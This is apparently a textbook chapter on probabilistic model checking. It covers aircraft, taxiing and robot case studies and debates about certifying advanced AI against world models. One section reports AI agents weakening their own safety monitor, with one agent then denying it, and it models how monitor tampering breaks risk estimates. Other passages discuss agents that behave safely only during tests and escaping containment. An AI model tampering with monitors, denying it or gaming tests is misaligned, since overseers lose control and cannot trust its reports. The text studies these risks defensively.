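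## Case reports: models compared with the systems they describe

Engineers who model aircraft and robots have long faced the question of whether a model records everything that matters. A correct result about a model can be false of the real system for five reasons:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The model lacks a state or an action | An agent weakens the monitor that watches it |
| A probability is wrong | Pilots react to warnings more slowly than the model assumes |
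| The next step depends on something the state doesn't record | Low sun spoils ten camera images in a row |
| A label or a perceived state is wrong | A robot counts a button press as a delivered parcel |
| The system changes after the check | Engineers release a new version of the software |

### An aircraft collision-avoidance system

ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb or descend if a collision is less than 40 seconds away. Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, developed it to succeed TCAS, whose fixed rules work poorly when pilots react unexpectedly. A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, exposed this weakness.

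Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, modelled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP. Each state records the difference in height, both climb rates, the last advice and whether the pilot is following it. Each step is one second, and the run ends when the two aircraft reach the same horizontal position. It counts as a near collision if their heights are then within 100 feet. The system, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a large table. This table is the MDP's policy, and fixing it reduces the MDP to a Markov chain.

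The main property was P=? [F near_collision], for encounters in which the aircraft start on a collision course. The next table gives three results for the same policy.

| Method | Height steps | Probability of a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 50 feet | 0.000485 |
| Model checking | 10 feet | 0.000290 |
| 38.8 million simulated encounters | none | 0.000248 to 0.000258 |

The coarse grid nearly doubles the estimated risk, so its error is conservative. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou saw the same trend at other resolutions but note that it isn't guaranteed. The simulation tests only the effect of the grid, because it uses the same equations as the model. Lincoln Laboratory also computed the ACAS X table from these equations, so a mistake in them would affect both the design and the check.

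The most important assumption is how quickly pilots react, which affects the computed risk far more than the grid does. In each second, a pilot who isn't yet following new advice starts to do so with probability 1/6, or 1/5 if the advice is urgent. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision is 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. If the pilot always reacts at once, it is at most 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower.

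In the model, the chance that a pilot reacts also stays at 1/6 each second, however long the pilot has ignored the advice. The probability that a pilot still hasn't reacted after 20 seconds is therefore (5/6)²⁰, or 0.026. Suppose that half of all pilots react with probability 1/3 each second and the other half have not noticed the warning at all. The chance of a reaction in the first second is still 1/6, but the chance of none within 20 seconds is 0.5. A developer who measured only the first second would not detect the difference.

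The model also omits some actions. In each second, the other aircraft either keeps its climb rate or changes it by about 312 feet per minute, before rounding to the grid. An aircraft following even the mildest ACAS X advice changes its climb rate by about 480 feet per minute each second, so it manoeuvres harder than the other aircraft in the model ever does. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer object that analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted the other aircraft's manoeuvres, which limits what their guarantees mean in real encounters.

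Von Essen and Giannakopoulou checked an earlier version of ACAS X because they had no access to the current one. Their numbers may not apply to later versions, even if the equations are perfect. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) describes a later analysis that computes, from every state of a Markov chain, the probability of an event and the most likely ways it occurs.

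These likely sequences can be useful even if the probabilities are wrong. In one that von Essen and Giannakopoulou found, the pilot reacts immediately, but the other aircraft first climbs and then descends at the wrong moment. They also found states in which a near collision is likely and ACAS X gives no advice. The probability of reaching one of these states is at most 0.3% from any starting state. An engineer can look up these states in the table and decide whether to change the entries, without trusting the 0.3%.

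### A neural network that steers by camera

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. No checker can list all possible images, so in their model the team replaced the camera and network with measured error rates.

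The model's probabilities come from 11,108 images for which the aircraft's true position was known. In 7,035 of them, the aircraft was heading roughly straight. The network classified 4,748 of these as straight, 2,139 as turned left and 148 as turned right. In the model, the network therefore classifies a straight heading as straight with probability 0.675, as left with probability 0.304 and as right with probability 0.021. The rest of the model is a simple controller with five positions and three headings.

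The properties give the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, meaning it is more than 8 metres from the line, and the probability that it turns by more than 35 degrees. The check covers a fixed number of steps because, over unlimited time, one of these failures is certain to occur in the model.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They derived its rules from the activity of the network's neurons. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another one, and after ten rejections in a row it stops. The guard accepted 82.1% of the test images, and the network was more accurate on those. From the published error rates, one can work out the results for the first three steps by hand:

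| Failure within three steps | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns by more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard more than halves both risks in the model. The percentages are not credible as failure rates for a real aircraft, partly because the grid is so coarse that the aircraft can go from the centre line to the grass in three steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave validation through hardware simulation to future work.

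They state that their analysis assumes independent images from a distribution that doesn't change. With independent images, the guard would reject ten in a row with probability 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But if low sun shines into the lens, it spoils the next image too. Wrong estimates can also persist across images. Two independent images would both make a straight heading look like a left turn with probability 0.304², or 0.09, but if errors persist, the probability could be as high as 0.304. The controller would then steer in the wrong direction for longer than the model predicts.

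A model built from measured rates can also omit transitions that are possible. Among 398 images of an aircraft far to the left of the line, the network never placed it on the right, so this error has probability zero in the model. But 398 images without the error only support an upper bound of about 0.75% on its probability, by the formula for harm-free trials. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the results, but left out transitions that didn't occur in the data. Even with this omission, the calculation exceeded their two-hour limit for runs longer than three steps, while PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a single estimate over 29 steps.

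### Service robots and drones

Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, used PRISM to plan the actions of real robots in offices and in a care home in Vienna, for up to four months at a time. PRISM first maximises the probability that the robot completes its task, then how much of the task it completes if the full task becomes impossible, for instance because a door is closed. Among the policies that tie on both, PRISM chooses the fastest.

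In a small simulated example, a robot has to visit three rooms and stay away from a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9. The best policy takes a detour around a passage where the robot might drift towards the exit, and it succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The expected time is 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 seconds for successful runs and 14.58 seconds for failed ones. The success probability assumes that the doors are independent. If a holiday closes all three on the same 10% of days, the robot succeeds with probability 0.9. Wrongly assuming independence is harmless here because it makes the predicted success probability too low, unlike in the earlier example of three barriers.

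The largest real site covered more than 2,000 square metres, with 94 locations and four doors that a person had to hold open. In one task, the robot had to collect an object from a sender and deliver it to a receiver, or return it if the receiver didn't take it. The model had 10,976 states. Its label for a successful pick-up was true if the sender had pressed a button on the robot's screen, and Lacerda and colleagues assumed that the sender had then put the object in the basket. If the sender left the basket empty after pressing the button, and the receiver pressed the button to send the robot away, the robot would satisfy the specification without delivering anything.

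Lacerda and colleagues report that the system ran for long periods, which shows that people can use such policies outside a laboratory. They don't compare the predicted success probabilities with how often the robots succeeded.

In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues modelled a drone that searches a small indoor area, taking the duration of each action from a detailed simulation. In one layout, a drone that recharges at a fixed battery level completes its mission with probability 0.949. PRISM found a recharging policy that raises this probability to 0.975 and halves the mission time.

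The objects have fixed positions in this model, so the computed policy can use their locations to decide when to recharge, but a real drone doesn't know where the objects are before it finds them. When Giaquinta and colleagues let the drone choose its route as well, they replace the positions with a probability of finding an object in each unexplored square, because the drone would otherwise fly straight to the objects. For an earlier version with a fixed controller, they had compared the PRISM results with simulation, but not with the success rate of real flights.

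### Predicted and observed success

None of these four studies compares a predicted failure rate with the failure rate of the physical system. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, comparing predicted success rates with observed ones, but only for a simulated agent.

The agent has to reach a goal in a square area without hitting a wall, and it sees the goal's position only with random errors. Peper and colleagues divide the area into 576 tiles and measure 200 position estimates from each. They then build a conservative abstraction, a model that includes more possible behaviour than the real system, in three steps:

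1. Replace each estimated probability with an interval, as in other models learned from data.
2. For each tile, include every tile that the agent might reach next from any of the first tile's corners.
3. Let PRISM assume the worst probabilities and the worst next tiles.

A worst-case bound for the model also holds for the real system, provided the model includes everything the system can do. Checking the controller's action at the corners of each tile is enough for a simple controller, but a neural network might choose an action in the middle of a tile that it chooses at none of the corners, and the model would then lack the resulting transition.

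Peper and colleagues test whether the model still fits a new environment by collecting 1,000 runs there. For each state, they compute the probability, given the new data, that the true probabilities lie within the model's intervals. Suppose the model's interval for the error rate in some state is 1% to 3%, and all error rates are considered equally likely before the new data. If 4 of 200 new estimates are wrong, the probability that the true error rate lies in the interval is 0.67. If 12 are wrong, it is below 0.01. The overall score is the median of these probabilities over all states.

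| Shift in the perceived goal | Predicted success | Observed success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (four data sets) | 0.58 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 0.58 to 1 | 0.505 | 0 |
| 2.60 | 0.58 to 1 | 0.263 | 0 |
| 3.00 | 0.58 to 1 | 0.025 | 0 |

The observed rate is within the predicted range when there is no shift, and when a large shift makes the prediction wrong, the score shows it. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The predicted range is so wide that a 40% failure rate would also have fallen within it. Peper and colleagues also left out shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't clearly assign them to either group, and small shifts are the hardest to detect in practice.

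The median is also a weak basis for a safety claim. It can be high even if the model is wrong in almost half of the states, and those may be the dangerous ones. Their theorem's guarantee holds only if the whole model fits. They chose the median because the lowest score over all states often reflects sparse data in one state rather than a real mismatch.

Only about a fifth of the transitions in the conservative abstraction also occurred in the real runs, and the extra ones lower the guaranteed success rate. That rate also depends heavily on the size of the tiles. In one comparison, it was 0.036 with tiles one unit wide and 0.9998 with tiles half as wide. A developer who gets a poor bound can therefore try a finer grid before changing the system. In a second test, on a car that has to climb a hill, the reported guarantee of 0.9991 applies to starting points where the car is already close to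 the top and moving fast.

### Checking assumptions during operation

Peper and colleagues do their test before deployment. A program can also check a model's assumptions while the system runs, by comparing each observed transition with the model.

If the model gives a transition probability zero and the transition happens, that one observation refutes the model. Other wrong probabilities take more observations to detect. Suppose an office robot's model assumes that each door is closed with probability 0.1. The robot's program could raise an alarm if it finds a door closed in 16 or more of 100 attempts. If the model is right and the attempts are independent, this happens with probability 0.04. If the true probability has risen to 0.2, it happens with probability 0.87.

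Watching for rare harmful events directly is far too slow. If the probability of harm per task rises from one in a million to two in a million, detecting the change takes millions of tasks. It is more practical to watch the common events that lead to harm, such as wrong position estimates or slow reactions, because a model computes the risk of harm from their probabilities.

TaxiNet's guard, which rejected 17.9% of the test images, could also serve this purpose. If it rejects half of the images on a foggy morning, conditions probably differ from those in the data, even if the network's estimates look normal. Ten rejections in a row also suggest a common cause, because ten independent images would almost never all be rejected. The guard then stops the aircraft, so its safety does not depend on a model that no longer applies.

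Such a program needs a safe response, like stopping or handing over to a person. An aircraft can stop safely on a taxiway but not in the air. The program can also check only what it observes. If the robot's sensors cannot detect whether the basket is empty, counting button presses will not show that the label is wrong.

### Updating the model

The system can re-estimate the probabilities and run the checker again instead of stopping. Lacerda and colleagues' robots learn from experience how likely they are to get from one place to another at a given hour and how long it takes. Before each task, the program builds an MDP with the current estimates, and PRISM computes a new policy and its success probability. For the delivery task, the whole process took less than seven seconds.

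This corrects wrong probabilities and accounts for gradual change, but it doesn't add missing states. If builders put a new wall across a corridor, the estimated probability of getting through drops to nearly zero, and the policy avoids the corridor. If they add a staircase that the map doesn't show, the robot's model has no state for falling down it.

New data can also be misleading because the policy determines where they come from. If a corridor is crowded for one week, the robot learns to avoid it, stops collecting data there and may never find out that it is clear again. Occasional exploration solves this problem for a delivery robot with little downside, but when an action is dangerous, trying it may be what the guarantee is supposed to prevent.

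### A monitor that agents weakened

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring. One agent later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that this happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't consider the incidents its most severe.

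A model that treats the monitor as a fixed part of the environment has no transition in which the agent switches it off. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1% of its tasks, and the monitor misses 0.1% of these attempts. The computed risk is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 per task. Now suppose the agent also has a 1 in 1,000 chance per task of switching the monitor off without anyone noticing. After 1,000 tasks, the monitor is off with probability 0.63, and once it is off, the risk is 1% per task. The original result is still correct for the model, but it doesn't apply to a system in which the agent can switch the monitor off.

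Splitting the system into parts doesn't avoid the problem. The earlier proof for an agent and its monitor relied on the claim that the monitor misses an alarm with probability at most 0.001, whatever the agent does. That claim is false if the agent can edit the monitor's settings.

The developer can add a variable to the model for whether the monitor is working, and the actions that change it. A check over all policies will then find the policy that switches off the monitor and then causes harm. No bound on the agent's average behaviour removes this policy, so the developer has to take away the agent's access to the monitor. Verifying whether an agent has permission to change a file is also much easier than verifying whether it will ever choose to.

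There may be other ways to weaken the monitor that nobody thought of. A runtime check can detect some of these by sending the monitor harmless test cases that it should flag. If the monitor has started to miss half of such cases, it will miss at least one of ten independent tests with probability 0.999. The test results and logs have to be stored where the agent can't change them, and the label "monitor working" must not depend on what the agent reports.

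## The argument over certifying advanced AI against a world model

The mismatches in the case reports would probably be worse for an advanced AI system, which may act in many environments and look for gaps in whatever restrains it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that a system is safe relative to an explicit model of the world. They consider tests too weak for this. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They hope for progress like that in bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

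They call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts, each with a counterpart in model checking.

| Part | Counterpart in model checking | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a Markov chain or MDP | models that an AI learns or writes, and probabilities for several rival models |
| Safety specification | a formula in PCTL or LTL | learned definitions of concepts such as "harm", and comparisons with what would otherwise have happened |
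| Verifier | PRISM, Storm or a certificate checker | weaker guarantees where a proof is out of reach |

The AI can affect the world only through outputs that the verifier has approved. This resembles a shield, except that an output can be a whole program or engineering design. Nobody has to understand the AI's neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model may be easier to understand than a good policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays it well. The comparison slightly overstates their case, because nobody has rules for a city as complete as those of chess.

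### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. The middle column shows where a careful use of probabilistic model checking would fit.

| Scale | Model checking | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the claim holds in every possible world |
| Specification, 0 to 7 | 3: hand-written formulas for limited properties | 7: everything people want, in every context |
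| Verifier, 0 to 10 | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Plain value iteration, PRISM's default for MDPs, does not meet Level 9, but interval iteration with safe rounding or a valid certificate would. Level 4 for world models requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. None of the aircraft and robot models in the case reports has such a proof.

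A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. A Level 9 proof about a Level 1 world model, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, would be rigorous, but the model might not resemble the world.

The paper is a research agenda. Its eight examples, from self-driving cars to stabilising the climate, describe possible solutions that no one has built. No developer has yet published such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

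### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of formal rules, so a proof can cover a system of symbols but not the world itself. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of that risk. By these figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

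Biology looks even harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares a similar demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

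A reader's reply to Dickson's post points out that one can ask a narrower question. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Proving this requires a model of the machine and a list of sequences, but no model of the human body. But their paper also describes an AI that verifies the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence. A list of known pathogens doesn't cover new ones, so Dickson's objection to that example still has no methodical answer.

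Where a detailed model is impossible, a conservative one may be enough. Suppose that people in a corridor walk at up to 2 metres per second, and that a robot drives at 1 metre per second and takes half a second to stop. The gap between them can shrink by at most 1.5 metres in that time, so a robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres will have stopped before they meet, whatever the person intends. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling human behaviour this way, as a range of possible choices instead of a prediction. The proof assumes that nobody runs or steps out of a doorway at closer range. In a crowded corridor the robot would hardly move, a drawback it shares with absolute shields.

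Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could endanger humanity only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This is one of their weaker replies, because an AI needs only one harmful plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover all of them. The AI can also correct its plan as it goes along, and its knowledge may be in a form that nobody can audit.

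Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and outside critics can challenge them. But a real-world test can reveal a problem that nobody thought to put in the model. That is a good reason to keep testing systems that have a proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues want both proofs and tests.

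### Bounding harm across several theories

A developer can account for uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the policy then meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.90 for 1,000 steps but only 0.37 for 10,000. They suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one. That keeps n small in each period, but the risk still accumulates across periods unless the model improves. The formula also doesn't provide a way to determine ε.

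Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper, proposes using many theories of the world at once. An AI estimates the probability of each theory T given the data D, written P(T | D), and the developer bounds the probability of harm across the theories that are still plausible. The multiple-environment models described earlier also include several candidate environments, but without probabilities.

As an illustration, take three theories about an agent, and suppose that it then completes 50 test tasks without harm.

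| Theory | Risk per task in real use | Probability before the tests | Probability after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is fairly safe | 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.988 |
| The agent is risky | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0006 |
| The agent is safe only during tests | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.012 |

The tests nearly eliminate the theory that the agent is simply risky, since such an agent would have only a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, probability of completing 50 tasks without harm. They can't count against the theory that the agent behaves well only during tests, since such an agent would also pass them. Averaged over the theories, the risk per task falls from 0.012 to 0.0022. A more cautious developer would use the highest risk among all theories with a probability of at least 1%, which is 0.1 both before and after the tests.

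The cautious bound holds if the true theory is among those the developer kept. If the AI never considered the true theory, neither number is very informative. As a partial check, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing whether the AI gives enough probability to models that scientists have already published. Exact calculation over all theories is also usually infeasible. Neural networks can approximate P(T | D), and the approximation should improve with more training, but a developer needs to know the size of the error at release.

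### World models that agents revise

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that agents learn their world models and keep verifying and revising them during use. The paper presents a vision and has no experiments. When an agent meets something new, it would go through a loop:

1. A language model proposes a specification, based on instructions or on the agent's first observations.
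2. It writes a world model as a program in a formal language such as PRISM's.
3. A checker such as Storm tests the program against the specification and may return a counterexample.
4. The language model revises the program or divides the task into smaller ones.
5. The agent acts, collects new observations and starts again.

Delgrange's example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. It finds a shortcut it has rarely used, and its world model predicts the route is safe because no forklift has appeared there yet. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. By the formula for harm-free trials, 20 trips without a forklift would show only, with 95% confidence, that a forklift appears on at most 14% of trips.

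This proposal addresses a weakness of fixed models, but Storm compares the program with the specification, not with the warehouse. If the language model leaves forklifts out of the program, Storm will confirm that the robot never hits one. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model during training when its programs pass verification, which could teach it to leave forklifts out unless the programs also have to predict observations it hasn't seen. Delgrange does want agents to measure how far their models are from the environment, and acknowledges that errors in the model or the specification may grow as the loop repeats.

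### Can anyone specify harm?

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to define the label "harm", and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on countless facts about the person who follows it. One could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but the label would then have to test for beliefs, as a label for deception would. Dickson adds that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so a definition of misinformation can't simply test for false content.

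A simple substitute for harm may work well until an AI optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. Once an agent meets P≤0.01 [F harm], it gains nothing by reducing the measured risk further, whereas a reward for continually reducing measured harm would keep encouraging it to exploit measurement errors. This removes only part of the pressure, because an agent rewarded for finishing its task quickly still benefits from any harmful shortcut that the harm label doesn't cover.

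The main reply is that partial specifications are useful. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts can also help. For a self-driving car, one can define a collision without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

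Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. This worst-case result doesn't prevent developers from proving that a login system works, for example, because they can often choose designs that are easy to verify. A harder problem for both mechanical and software engineers is that an untrustworthy AI could hide a flaw in a part of the design that the specification doesn't mention.

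### What cheap proofs change

Proofs about software used to take experts years, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system. AI is changing this. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved long-open problems in mathematics and computer science, including the linear-programming problem that Huiberts described, and proof checkers confirmed some of the results step by step. As with Storm's certificates, nobody has to trust the AI that found such a proof, because a small program can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Such a program could also check a long safety proof.

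Better provers could also get around state-space explosion. Suppose a system has a danger level that starts at 1. Each step raises it by one with probability 0.4 or lowers it by one with probability 0.6. The run ends safely at level 0, and harm occurs at level 20. Now give each level k the value 1.5ᵏ⁻²⁰, which is 1 at the harmful level. One step multiplies this value, on average, by

0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6/1.5 = 1.

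Since the average value never rises, the starting value of 1.5⁻¹⁹, or about 0.00045, is an upper bound on the probability of harm. A similar formula would work if harm occurred only at level one million, but Storm's certificates would need a number for every level. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* discusses certificates of this kind in which a neural network replaces the formula. They are hard to find but much easier to check, so they suit a setup in which an AI searches for them and a simple program verifies them.

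If each step in the real system raises the danger level with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, the true probability of harm is 1/20, over 100 times the bound, even though the proof contains no error. This problem rarely arises in pure mathematics, because a theorem's statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. In a safety proof, the statement includes the whole world model and the definition of harm, which are the parts people disagree about. Ammann likewise argues that as proving scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

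Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help more with proving than with modelling. Cheap AI labour may still help with the audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems criticise specifications and look for cases where two candidates conflict. This search can find mistakes but can't show that none remain.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. The machine's circuits may differ from the design, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see which system is answering. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building up from simple verified hardware, including sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. Ammann still listed the problem as open in 2026.

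### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this line of research. Dalrymple was the first director of the programme, which began in 2024. Ammann, who has since taken over, says it was meant to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

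The programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose because general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to tools for modelling and proof. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

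The applications now focus on cybersecurity, with eight projects and £22 million in funding. In its current call for proposals, ARIA asks teams to build critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, under stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. A separate team then attacks each finished system.

The link to probabilistic model checking is clearest in the theory projects. ARIA lists 22 of them, including one at York on modelling and verifying probabilistic systems and one at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents. Ammann's plan also includes specifications in probabilistic temporal logic, such as a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

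ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not to a failure to model the world. Even so, the new focus avoids much of the modelling problem, because a program's code is available in full. The main assumptions are about the hardware and the attacker, and the attacking team can test those on the real system. In an earlier US programme, HACMS, verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

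Verifying software that an AI wrote doesn't show that the AI itself is safe. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety or compete with general-purpose AI. Verifying software comes closest to making AI safe in ARIA's work on containing AI agents. A proof that an agent can't escape its container, or change the monitor's settings from inside it, wouldn't require a model of the agent's goals. The guarantee would still depend on the hardware and on everything people let out of the container because the agent's work is useful to them.
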